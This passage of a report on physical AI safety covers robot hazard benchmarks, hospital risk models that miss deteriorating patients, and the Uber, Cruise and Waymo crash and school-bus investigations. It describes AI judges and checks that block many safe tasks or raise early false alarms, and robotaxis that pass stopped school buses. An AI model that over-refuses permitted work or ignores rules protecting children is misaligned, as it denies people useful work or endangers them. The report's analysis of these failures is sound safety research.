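Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, they generated demonstrations of refusal, in which the robot receives an unsafe order, approaches the object and then returns to its resting position. They mixed these with an equal number of safe demonstrations. In simulation, π0 then completed 4% of unsafe tasks, down from 33%, while its success on safe tasks stayed at 36%. On the real arm, unsafe completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4%.

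The improvement is impressive, but the refusals came from the same scenario generator as the tests. They also worked best where the unsafe order looked or sounded different from the safe one, as with an electrical outlet. Most of the remaining failures in simulation involved pairs that were easy to confuse, such as those with the baby. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the robots had partly learned which orders look forbidden. If so, the robots might obey a new kind of harmful order and refuse a harmless order that resembles a harmful one.

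The other remedy was to have a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, judge the robot's planned actions. The model, which needed no further training, receives the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned action, and it can stop the robot before it acts. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the test and 93% of hazards to people, but it also blocked a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. It caught none of the hazards to property. When the robot was about to throw valuables away, the model rated the risk at 0.1 out of 1 and let the robot continue.

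The judge relied mostly on the text, catching 92% of hazards from the text alone and 24% from the image alone. In HazardArena, the two versions of a task have different instructions, and one such as "Place the phone onto the cooktop" makes the danger fairly clear. If a child climbed onto the counter halfway through a harmless task, the instruction would stay the same, so a judge that relies on the text could miss the danger.

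Another weakness is the delay, since each judgement took about three seconds. To avoid holding up the robot, the system ran the judge once at the start and then about every 20 control steps, using the latest judgement in between. This works for a stove that stays hot, but less well for a child who moves.

### Warnings in time

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models can warn of a hazard while it is developing. The researchers used a video generator and a physical simulator to make 438 videos of household robots doing something dangerous. For each video, people marked when the movement towards danger became visible, when the harm became unavoidable and when it happened. A warning is on time if it comes after the first of these moments and at least 0.2 seconds before the second.

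| Model | Too early | On time | Late, but before the harm | Missed | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54% | 22% | 15% | 9% | 28.4 |
| HD-Guard | 25% | 15% | 28% | 32% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 14% | 19% | 29% | 21.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 15% | 9% | 10% | 18.4 |

Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 94% of the videos, but in two thirds of them it gave the warning before the robot did anything dangerous. Every video in the test contains a hazard, so a program that always gave a warning at the first frame would flag 100%. A test with harmless videos would measure how often each model gives false alarms. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 both date from 2025, and newer models may have better timing.

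In Pu and colleagues' own system, HD-Guard, a small model screens the video continuously, stops the robot if it detects an obvious danger, and passes doubtful cases to a larger model. This raised the small model's score by 38% with hardly any extra delay. The total delay was still 3.1 seconds, and Pu and colleagues note that such hazards typically unfold within one second. They argue that HD-Guard's tendency to warn early makes up for the delay. This can work on average, but a warning that comes early for no visible reason may be a false alarm that happened to precede an accident.

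### Predicting what a movement will cause

None of these tests requires a robot to work out what its own next movement would do. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to requiring this. It keeps the instruction and the objects the same and changes only how the objects are arranged. A robot clearing a desk picks up a book. In the safe layout, this is harmless. In the hazardous layout, a heavy object rests on the book and falls. In the control layout, the heavy object stands beside the book, so the scene looks unusual but lifting the book is still harmless. A robot that reacted only to unusual scenes would change its behaviour in both the hazardous and control layouts, while one that predicted outcomes would change it only in the hazardous layout.

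Unlike in HazardArena, a system can't get the answer from the wording. Liu and colleagues also checked in a simulator that each hazard stays inactive until the robot acts, and that the usual action triggers it.

They tested five robot policies, and then tested them again with a separate program that predicts the consequences of each proposed action.

| Policy | Harm, hazardous layout | Harm, control layout | Harm, hazardous layout, with the check | Safe layout completed | Safe layout completed, with the check |
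|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 92.9% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 95.7% | 86.4% |
| ACT | 84.3% | 0.7% | 7.9% | 85.7% | 82.1% |
| RT-2 | 81.4% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 84.3% | 80.0% |
| OpenVLA | 80.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 81.4% | 77.1% |
| RDT | 78.6% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 88.6% | 84.3% |

Without the check, the policies took the same first eight actions in the safe and hazardous layouts in more than 90% of pairs. They had no trouble finding the right object. People shown a sample of 30 scenes could tell the hazardous ones from the others with about 96% accuracy. When Liu and colleagues asked models directly to predict the consequences, the models' accuracy was close to chance.

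Two other systems, Cosmos Policy and DreamZero, have world models that can predict what will happen next, but they still caused harm in 81% and 86% of the hazardous layouts, respectively. A world model evidently doesn't help much if its predictions leave out the falling object or don't affect the choice of action.

The separate check is an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model. Liu and colleagues trained it on scenes from their own simulator, each with an image, a proposed action, a label ("safe" or "hazardous") and a sentence describing the result. If the check predicts harm, it blocks the action and the robot plans again. Across the five policies, it cut the average rate of harm from 83% to 7%, but also lowered the success rate in safe layouts by about five percentage points. It took between 158 and 171 milliseconds, compared with three seconds for HazardArena's judge.

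Training on outcomes seems to have helped. With the same computing budget, the trained check reduced harm by 76 percentage points, compared with 60 for having a model compare the predicted outcomes of several actions and 47 for asking it to reason step by step.

On physical robots, the check cut harm from 82% to 20% of trials and hardly changed the success rate in safe layouts. It did worst when something stood in the robot's way. The robots still caused a collision in 35% to 50% of those trials, depending on the policy.

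The evidence that the check can handle novel situations is encouraging but limited. Liu and colleagues kept a fifth of the scene templates out of its training, and harm was only slightly more common on these, at 6% to 11%. However, these templates involve the same seven types of hazard as the ones used in training. A check that has learned that things fall when a robot removes their support may do well with a new stack of objects and badly with a gas leak. Liu and colleagues also measured how often the robots avoided harm in hazardous layouts, but not how often they finished the task. A robot that always stopped in these layouts would score perfectly, even though stopping is the wrong choice in some emergencies.

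### Patients who get worse on paper

Hospital risk models often receive measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure as numbers, so they don't have to find the danger in an image, as robots do. A mortality model uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the patient will die, and a high value should alert a doctor.

Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested hospital risk models in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (*Communications Medicine*, 2025). They call a model responsive if its predicted risk changes when a patient's condition becomes critical. Ordinary tests on past patients can easily miss a lack of responsiveness. If one patient in a hundred is in a critical state, a model that misjudges two thirds of those patients and nobody else would still be right for more than 99% of all patients.

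They therefore tested the models with what Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025) calls "test patients". Constructing a patient lets a tester change one thing at a time. As a hypothetical example, a tester could copy a stable patient's record, lower only the blood pressure, from 120 to 60, and compare the two scores. Real records rarely contain two patients who differ in only one measurement.

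One of their methods was gradient ascent, which searches for changes that raise a model's output. In its general form, it repeats the step

x ← x + η · ∇f(x),

where x is the list of a patient's readings, f(x) is the predicted risk, ∇f(x) is the direction in which the risk rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. If the search has to push the readings far beyond a dangerous level before the risk rises, the model isn't responsive enough. Pias and colleagues also used a neural activation map, which shows how strongly the units inside a network respond to an input. If they respond to a dying patient much as they do to a healthy one, the difference has disappeared before the network calculates its score.

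Models that predict deaths in hospital failed to recognise 66% of cases with critically abnormal vital signs or other evidence of severe decline, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI models struggle to detect patient deterioration*. Models that predict five-year survival with breast or lung cancer also often responded too weakly. Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025) specifies that the 66% figure applies to some models trained only on existing patient data. The figure comes from tests on deliberately critical cases. Hospitals using such models wouldn't necessarily overlook two thirds of their dying patients, because nurses and bedside alarms would notice many of them.

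Patient data could plausibly produce such a model for at least two reasons. First, extreme readings are rare, so errors on them add little to the loss during training. Second, the records show what happened after treatment. Suppose that doctors treat 100 patients with very low blood pressure at once, and 10 of them die. A model that gives such patients a 10% risk fits the data well. But if the program's low score led staff to delay treatment, the risk for the next patient could be far higher. This is another example of the difference between association and intervention, and more records of promptly treated patients would not show the effect of delaying treatment.

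### Steadiness and responsiveness

A common way of making models more reliable could make this problem worse. Engineers often want a model to be robust, meaning that small errors in its input don't change its output much. They can require that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for any two inputs x and x′. The smaller the constant L, the steadier the model. Nelson, who reports on health technology for TechTarget, relays a warning from the researchers that improving this measure may leave medical models even less sensitive to changes in a patient's condition.

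Suppose a 40-point fall in blood pressure should raise a model's predicted risk from 5% to 60%. The predicted risk then has to rise by an average of about 1.4 percentage points for each point that blood pressure falls. If engineers limit the change to 0.5 percentage points for each point of blood pressure, the same fall can't raise the predicted risk above 25%, however much data the model trains on.

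A faulty sensor and a failing heart can change a reading by the same amount. A doctor treats the two changes differently, but the formula treats all changes of the same size alike. As in the test with the cardboard box and the shoe, a model needs some information about consequences to identify the changes that don't matter.

Pias and colleagues therefore stress that medical knowledge is important in addition to patient data. Models could be given some of this knowledge by training them on constructed critical cases labelled by doctors, much as Liu and colleagues trained their check on simulated accidents. This would help mainly with the kinds of dangerous states included in those cases.

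### Where the danger signal gets lost

In the robots, the danger signal seems to disappear in different places for different hazards. A general vision-language model can identify from an instruction that putting a fork in a power socket is dangerous, while a vision-language-action model (VLA) trained only on safe tasks continues with the task. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on movements suppresses or bypasses safety knowledge that the underlying language model already has. This is consistent with the weaker surprise that Vo and Phung measured in the movement-generating part of their networks, and with the gap between written reasons and planned paths in driving models. But the judge in HazardArena was a separate model from the one inside the robots, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

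That explanation doesn't fit EnvTrap, where the models could not predict the outcome. Liu and colleagues found that models were much better at answering questions such as whether one object supports another than at judging what an action would cause. The relevant fact was often available, but the models did not infer from "the book supports the vase" that the vase would fall if they took the book. Training a robot to refuse bad orders would not help here, because the robot had not received a bad order.

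The hospital models receive readings that show danger but fail to reflect it in their scores. Better sensors wouldn't help, and neither would a better link between judgement and action, since a doctor decides what to do. A simple written rule might help, such as an alarm that sounds whenever blood pressure falls below a fixed level. This rule needs no training data and would catch many of the dangerous readings that a fitted model underestimates. It would not catch dangerous combinations of individually normal readings, and detecting those is the main reason for fitting a model.

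## Two crash investigations

Written rules like that blood-pressure alarm can also fail in cases their writers didn't anticipate. In Tempe in 2018, an Uber test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, but it never braked for her. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran over a woman, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Each car's sensors detected the woman it hit, and rules that engineers had written strongly influenced what the car did next.

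### Tempe: a new label and a lost history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) on a dry, lit road. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's records to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

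NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software predicted where objects would go. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and the label determined the object's goal. The goal of a vehicle in a lane, for example, was normally to follow the lane. The software combined this goal with the object's tracking history (its previously detected positions). An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

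Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions. Calculating velocity requires at least two positions, so after each change the software treated her as a new object of unknown speed.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
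| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer round her. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency for the first time. It still predicted a bicycle travelling along the car's lane, although she was crossing it.

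The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. Uber's engineers had not designed it to assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her velocity, but only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian.

Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing in the middle of a block, and Uber trained operators to expect them. Its cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times. The situation was novel only for the part of the software that predicted paths.

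Even a very crude forecast of the woman's path would have predicted the collision in time for the car to stop. Judging by the road dimensions in the NTSB's report, she was about 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before impact and about 20 feet from it at 3.9 seconds, so she was walking at nearly 6 feet per second. A straight line through those two positions puts her about 42 feet from the median at impact, and the car's lane ran from about 33 to 47 feet. According to the NTSB, full braking at any time in the 1.9 seconds after she reached the second position would have stopped the car before it hit her.

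### A one-second wait

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. When the software did detect the emergency, it held back its braking for one second while it checked that the danger was real, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the car would brake up to its limit if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

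Because the rule counted only whether a collision happened, it gave hard braking no value once a collision was unavoidable, even though a slower impact usually does less damage. By estimates based on the speeds in the NTSB's table, braking at 7 m/s² from the moment of recognition would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph, or to between 30 and 35 mph with the limit on how quickly braking could increase. Uber's engineers chose both that limit and the 7 m/s² maximum, since the brakes could have slowed the car at about 9 m/s².

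The Volvo's original emergency braking would probably have done better. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two sets of radar were likely to interfere, and because the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk, assuming perfect sensors. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The car missed her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the scene on a test track with a dummy, which the standard Volvo either avoided or hit after slowing down considerably.

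### The operator

Uber relied on a human operator to deal with such emergencies. The operator looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards where she had put it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

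The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her. It also listed several contributing factors:

- Uber assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about their tendency to stop paying attention.
- The pedestrian, whose blood contained methamphetamine, crossed outside a crosswalk.
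- Arizona did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.

The operator's inattention mattered so much because Uber relied on her to handle emergencies, so this finding doesn't mean that the software performed acceptably. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and that they detect failures less well when failures are rare. A human supervisor is therefore a weak substitute for software that considers consequences, and may become weaker as the software improves.

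Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked without the delay, even when braking could only soften an impact. In a simulation of the crash, the new version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because Uber's engineers knew about this crash when they tested the new version, the simulation is evidence that they repaired these faults, but only weak evidence of how the software would handle another unfamiliar situation.

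### San Francisco: the first two impacts

The Cruise crash happened on the evening of 2 October 2023. In its first meetings with regulators, Cruise did not point out that its car had dragged the woman, and California later suspended its permit for driverless cars. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash and published a redacted version of the analysis together with a law firm's report on the company's dealings with regulators (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merges the two reports into a single timeline and recommends assuming that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

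The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her own signal. The robotaxi was tracking her. Its learned prediction software forecast that she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived, so it kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while she crossed its lane. The forecast was correct, but oncoming traffic then blocked her way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan.

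The robotaxi's predictions 4.8 seconds before it hit the woman were consistent with a collision between her and the Nissan. However, its software considered only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they would hit each other. The Nissan struck her at about 22 mph, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. She was on the Nissan for 1.7 seconds and then landed in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it and 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The robotaxi sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel then ran over her.

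### Whether the robotaxi could have predicted it

Exponent found that the Cruise robotaxi's collision with a pedestrian "may not have been avoidable", and it listed the car's lack of anticipation as a contributing factor. Cruise and Fox Business made stronger claims. Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her", and Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that Exponent had found the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident.

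Exponent argued that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It assumed that a driver surprised at night takes 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to react and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop. That adds up to at least 3.1 seconds, but the two impacts were only 2.9 seconds apart. On these figures, the quickest driver would have stopped only slightly too late and would have been moving slowly at impact.

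A computer can react faster. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed the woman if it had started braking the moment she landed in its lane. It could hardly have reacted to the landing that quickly, but after the Nissan struck her, it had about 2.1 seconds to start braking. A person who has just been hit a few feet away could plausibly end up in the next lane, and this possibility was reason enough to slow down, even though nobody could have predicted exactly how she would fall.

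Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent accepts that the robotaxi can accelerate towards a pedestrian because its prediction is confident, but compares the robotaxi with an ordinary human when it reacts late. He adds that California law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when approaching someone in a crosswalk. The US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two reports of crashes and two of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

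### Stop or pull over

The robotaxi came to a stop 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software could respond to a collision by staying where it was or by pulling over out of traffic. The choice depended on who or what else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. For a collision with a pedestrian, the published parts of Exponent's analysis imply roughly the following procedure:

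1. If the impact was at the front, make an emergency stop and stay there.
2. If the impact was at the side, stop in the outermost lane. If the car is already in that lane, stay there. Otherwise, drive to it.

Two errors produced the wrong result. First, the software misjudged the woman's position, partly because the body of the car hid her from its lidar, and it registered a side impact. Second, the map mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane, so the software wrongly treated the car as outside that lane. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car still.

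Instead, the car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software only briefly detected the legs and did not label or track them. The car recorded a traction-control event 3.8 seconds after the impact because her body was resisting its movement. At 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel had turned so differently from the others that the car began to stop, and it came to rest three seconds later.

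The software could have moved the car as much as 100 feet. The car stopped early because a diagnostic indicated a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to the law firm's report, quoted in The Autopian. The software therefore treated the wheel's strange behaviour as an equipment fault and did not link it to the woman who had just disappeared.

Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging her. They had slightly delayed video and sound. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for their approval before moving.

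In November 2023, Cruise recalled all 950 copies of its driverless software. The company said that a car with the updated collision-detection software would have stayed where it was. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles, so ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the fault beforehand. But a fleet driving 2 million miles a week would encounter it between once every five weeks and once a year.

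### Learned parts and written parts

The table shows where the failures occurred in both cases. "Unclear" in the last column means that the published documents don't show whether Uber or Cruise had trained that part on data.

| Failure | Type | Learned or designed |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe: the label kept changing | Perception | Unclear, probably learned |
| Tempe: each change discarded the history | Predicted outcome | Designed |
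| Tempe: no expectation that people cross away from crosswalks | Predicted outcome | Designed |
| Tempe: one-second wait, and no hard braking to soften an impact | Hand-written rule | Designed |
| San Francisco: no check for a collision between the Nissan and the woman | Predicted outcome | Unclear |
| San Francisco: wrong position for the woman, so a side impact | Perception | Unclear |
| San Francisco: wrong lane edge on the map | Map | Unclear |
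| San Francisco: pulling over without checking for a person underneath | Hand-written rule | Designed |

Engineers designed several of the decisive parts of these systems rather than training them. A better-trained network might have labelled the woman in Tempe correctly, but if it had recognised the danger just as late, the car would still have waited one second. The crashes are therefore stronger evidence that these cars did not reason about consequences than that learning has some limit.

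The rules reflected consequences that engineers had considered in advance. Violent braking for false alarms can cause crashes, and a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to have its cars pull over. But each car followed its rule even when the circumstances made doing so dangerous.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows what reconsidering it would involve. If staying in the lane has an expected harm of 1 unit and dragging a person does 1,000 units, moving is better only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 1,000. That chance is surely much higher when the car has just hit something after losing track of a pedestrian a few feet away.

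Replacing the written rules with learned ones might not have helped. Recordings of driving contain very few cases of people trapped under cars, so a network trained to copy drivers might also have learned to pull over after a collision.

### What a careful driver would infer

In Tempe, a careful driver could have predicted, without deciding whether the shape ahead was a cyclist or a pedestrian, that it would probably keep crossing the road, because it had already been crossing for several seconds. Uber's software relied too heavily on pedestrians following the rules. Signs on the median directed people to the crosswalk, but the median also had brickwork that looked like a path. Arizona law requires pedestrians outside crosswalks to give way, but it also requires drivers to take care not to hit them.

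In San Francisco, a careful driver would have connected the bump with the woman who had just disappeared from view. Exponent acknowledges that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would have investigated before driving on. Connecting the bump with the woman depends on knowing that people continue to exist when they are out of sight. The video models tested on IntPhys 2, which covers this principle, did little better than chance.

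Koopman draws several lessons for designers:

- A confident prediction that a pedestrian will move away is a risky reason to accelerate towards them.
- A collision in the next lane is a danger to respond to, even if somebody else caused it.
- Before a car moves after a crash, it should be clear where every pedestrian and cyclist is, including whether anyone is underneath.
- Good sensors and fast reactions do not guarantee safety, because the harder problem is to interpret and predict what is happening.

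He also warns against letting developers decide which situations are too far-fetched to plan for. Cruise employees used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the woman in such a crash.

Engineers could turn each of these lessons into another rule, which would probably help in similar crashes. To test whether a car can make the inference itself, they could simulate the same bump twice, once after a pedestrian disappears beside the car and once after a plastic crate does. The car should stay still in the first case but might reasonably pull over in the second.

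### One crash and the rate of crashes

Investigators can establish in detail how a crash happened, because the car's records show what the software registered and did at each moment. They can't establish how often such crashes happen, because they study the cases that went wrong and there are no comparable reports on the many occasions when a car handled a strange situation well.

Cruise described the San Francisco crash as the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than 5 million miles. One injury in 5 million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about one in 900,000 miles and one in 200 million miles (95% confidence interval), so comparing robotaxis with human drivers requires far more data.

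Both systems also predate the vision-language-action models for driving described earlier. Uber's software dates from early 2018, and the recalled Cruise software from October 2021 to October 2023. Both companies changed the faulty parts after the crashes. The robotaxi incidents of 2025 and 2026 are better evidence of how current systems behave.

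## Robotaxis at school buses, near a school and in a power cut

Waymo's robotaxis drive about two million miles a week. In the autumn of 2025, some of them passed school buses that were letting children off. In December, many stalled at dark traffic lights during a power cut, and in January 2026 one hit a child near a school. The cars mostly reacted quickly to what their sensors detected. They did worse when the right action depended on the purpose of a rule or on someone still out of sight, and their usual fallback of stopping to ask a person also caused problems.

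### Past the stop arm

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and other drivers must wait. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car first stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side.

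Atlanta's school district counted six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 in the first months of the school year. A student was still in the road in one of the Austin cases, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

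In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars. It explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and, between 5 and 17 November, installed a correction that puts waiting for the bus ahead of keeping out of its way.

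The incidents continued, and Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported one more on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026.

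The majority of incidents after the correction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction, while NHTSA's query came almost a year after it. If the cars illegally passed 10 buses a month before the correction and 4 a month during eight months of school afterwards, 32 of the 52 incidents would have come after the correction, even though the rate had fallen by 60%. Still, a correction that removed the cause should have left almost no incidents.

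Waymo's reply isn't conclusive either, because a citation requires somebody to record and report the violation, and the first event that Waymo traced to the fault didn't lead to a citation.

### A rule without its purpose

One interpretation is that the cars followed a rule about school buses without representing its purpose. Drivers have to wait because children may cross and the bus may hide them. Anyone who understands this also understands that a bus with its stop arm out is not trying to leave, so a waiting car can't be holding it up. Waymo's explanation fits this interpretation fairly well. The software had to reconcile two instructions, to wait for the bus and to stay out of its way, and a wrong prediction decided which one it followed. Waymo describes no step at which the chance of a child crossing affected the choice.

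It is less clear that the cars learned the rule from data. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reports that Waymo uses AI to predict the behaviour of other road users, so the part that changed was probably learned. But Waymo has not said whether the two instructions came from data or from its engineers. The correction changed the instructions' order of priority, which would be natural if engineers had written them.

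Faulty perception may explain some cases. In Atlanta, the car approached from the right of the bus, so it may have had a poor view of the stop arm on the left. The faulty release behind the recall can't explain every case, because Atlanta's cases began in May, three months before that release.

The car's internal records could show which of these explanations is right. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for videos of each incident, along with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. If the software did not detect the flashing lights, perception failed. If it detected the lights but predicted that the bus was about to pull out, the recalled fault was still present. If perception and prediction were both correct and the car drove on anyway, the fault lay in how the software weighed its options. NHTSA also asked how many times each car had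 encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate the cars' failure rate or check the claim by Waymo's chief safety officer, reported in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), that the updated cars handle school buses better than human drivers do.

A tester could use an ice-cream van with children around it to check whether a car can apply the purpose of the school-bus rule in other situations. Even complete records of how cars behave around school buses would not show this. The van has no stop arm, and the law may not require anyone to wait, but it attracts children and hides them much as a school bus does. A car that responds only to lights and stop arms would pass the van without slowing down.

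Practice with more buses doesn't address this, and it may not have been enough to stop the school bus violations. A trade report reprinted by the Oregon Legislature says Waymo tested two cars for four hours in a parking lot with seven school buses from different manufacturers. The official who supplied the buses said two or three more violations followed.

### Asking a person

A car may not need to foresee every kind of harm if it can recognise that it is unsure, stop, and ask a person who understands the situation. Waymo's cars already do this through remote assistance, but an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how it can fail.

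NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A bus had stopped on a road with two lanes in each direction, and its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. A Waymo car without passengers, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car passed while it waited. An agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the driver behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

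The car did the hard part correctly. It detected something that might require it to wait, and it waited. Its mistake was to treat one person's answer as settling the matter. NTSB has not published how confident the software was, but invented numbers show what it could have calculated. Suppose the software put the chance of active signals at 90%, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

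(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%.

A short wait is a minor harm compared with hitting a child, so at 16% the car should have stayed put and either asked again or waited until the arms on the bus folded in.

The question also made poor use of the agent. It was about a label, like the ones the Uber software kept changing for the woman in Tempe, and a yes-or-no answer left no room for anything else the agent might know about children and buses. Asking "Could a child be about to cross?" would have drawn on knowledge the car lacked, though an agent who misread the video might have got that wrong too.

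Asking for help therefore works only if the car detects that it is unsure, which no detector can do every time. The car must also ask a useful question, and the agent must see enough to answer it correctly. There must be enough time for an answer, and waiting for it must be safe. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how much robotaxi companies use remote staff.

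Five human drivers passed the bus that morning, so human behaviour is a low standard here. The comparison is relevant to whether robotaxis are safer than people, but it doesn't show that the car or the agent considered the children.

People at the company can also consider the consequences of what the cars do. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and a week after the correction was complete, an NHTSA official asked the company whether it would comply (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined, according to Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He asks what criteria a company should use to suspend service once there is proof that its cars are breaking traffic law, and points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars instead. A suspension would not have required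 the software to understand anything about children, but it would have removed the service during some of the busiest hours of the day.

Waymo argued in its recall report that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. A fast reaction can indeed make up for a bad decision if the child is visible early enough, but children often step out from in front of the bus, which hides them until the last moment. A collision eleven days after the Austin incident shows how much a fast reaction can do in such a case.

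### A child behind a parked car

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned into the next street, where five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the fifth vehicle and ran across the road in front of that vehicle. The fourth, a large SUV, stood between her and the Waymo car. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked and hit her near its right headlight, and she reported minor injuries.

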